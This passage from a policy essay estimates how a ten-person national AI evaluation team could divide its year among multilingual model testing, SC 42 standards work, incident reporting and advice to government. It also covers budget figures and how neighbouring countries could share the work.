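A coalition also can't create expertise simply by combining weak teams. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) described middle powers as struggling with an "ever-widening AI capacity gap". Ten countries with one evaluator each could form a useful team, but they would still lack a frontier developer's computing power and model access.

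### What could ten people do in a year?

Suppose a country hires ten people who each work 220 days a year, or 2,200 days in total. The figures below are assumptions for illustration, not records from a real institute:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Management, recruitment and security | 440 |
| Two rounds of testing in a local language | 200 |
| One joint test with other countries | 300 |
| Collecting and checking incident reports | 440 |
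| Four SC 42 projects and both yearly plenaries | 160 |
| Advice to ministers and regulators | 330 |
| UN, regional and summit meetings | 110 |
| Training, illness and unexpected work | 220 |
| Total | 2,200 |

A country without a large institute could run the language tests because much of the work is simple. The Network's February 2025 exercise used roughly 600 prompts per language. If each prompt took 15 minutes to translate and five to check, that work would take 200 hours. If two models answered every prompt and two people each spent five minutes grading every answer, grading would take another 200 hours. Together, these tasks would take about 53 working days in the first round and about 27 in the second, when the team could reuse the translations. The team would spend the remaining 120 days choosing the prompts, running the models and analysing the results.

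The team would have to give up the most in standards work. If each project took 30 days a year, following all 61 projects that SC 42 had in September 2025 would take 1,830 days, or 83% of the team's time. The team would have to ignore 57 of them and risk missing a clause its country would later regret. Kerry and colleagues see an advantage in having many overlapping international bodies, because others can carry on if one fails, but each additional body also gives a team this size more papers to read.

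The team would also have to leave out studies of human uplift and most specialist tests of whether models help with weapons, and it should probably not test agents on the live internet. Sending one person abroad on a year's exchange would use up the reserve for training, illness and unexpected work.

If each employee cost $100,000 a year, including overheads, the team would need $1 million a year before it paid for computing. A grant of $2 million would cover these costs for two years, but many international standards take longer than that to write. The government would need to take over the funding before the grant ran out, or the team might leave in the middle of a draft.

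Neighbouring countries could get more from these resources by dividing up the work. Instead of all following the same four SC 42 projects, four such teams could each follow a different four and cover 16 between them. Each team would have to trust the others to warn it about any clause that could cause problems in its own country.
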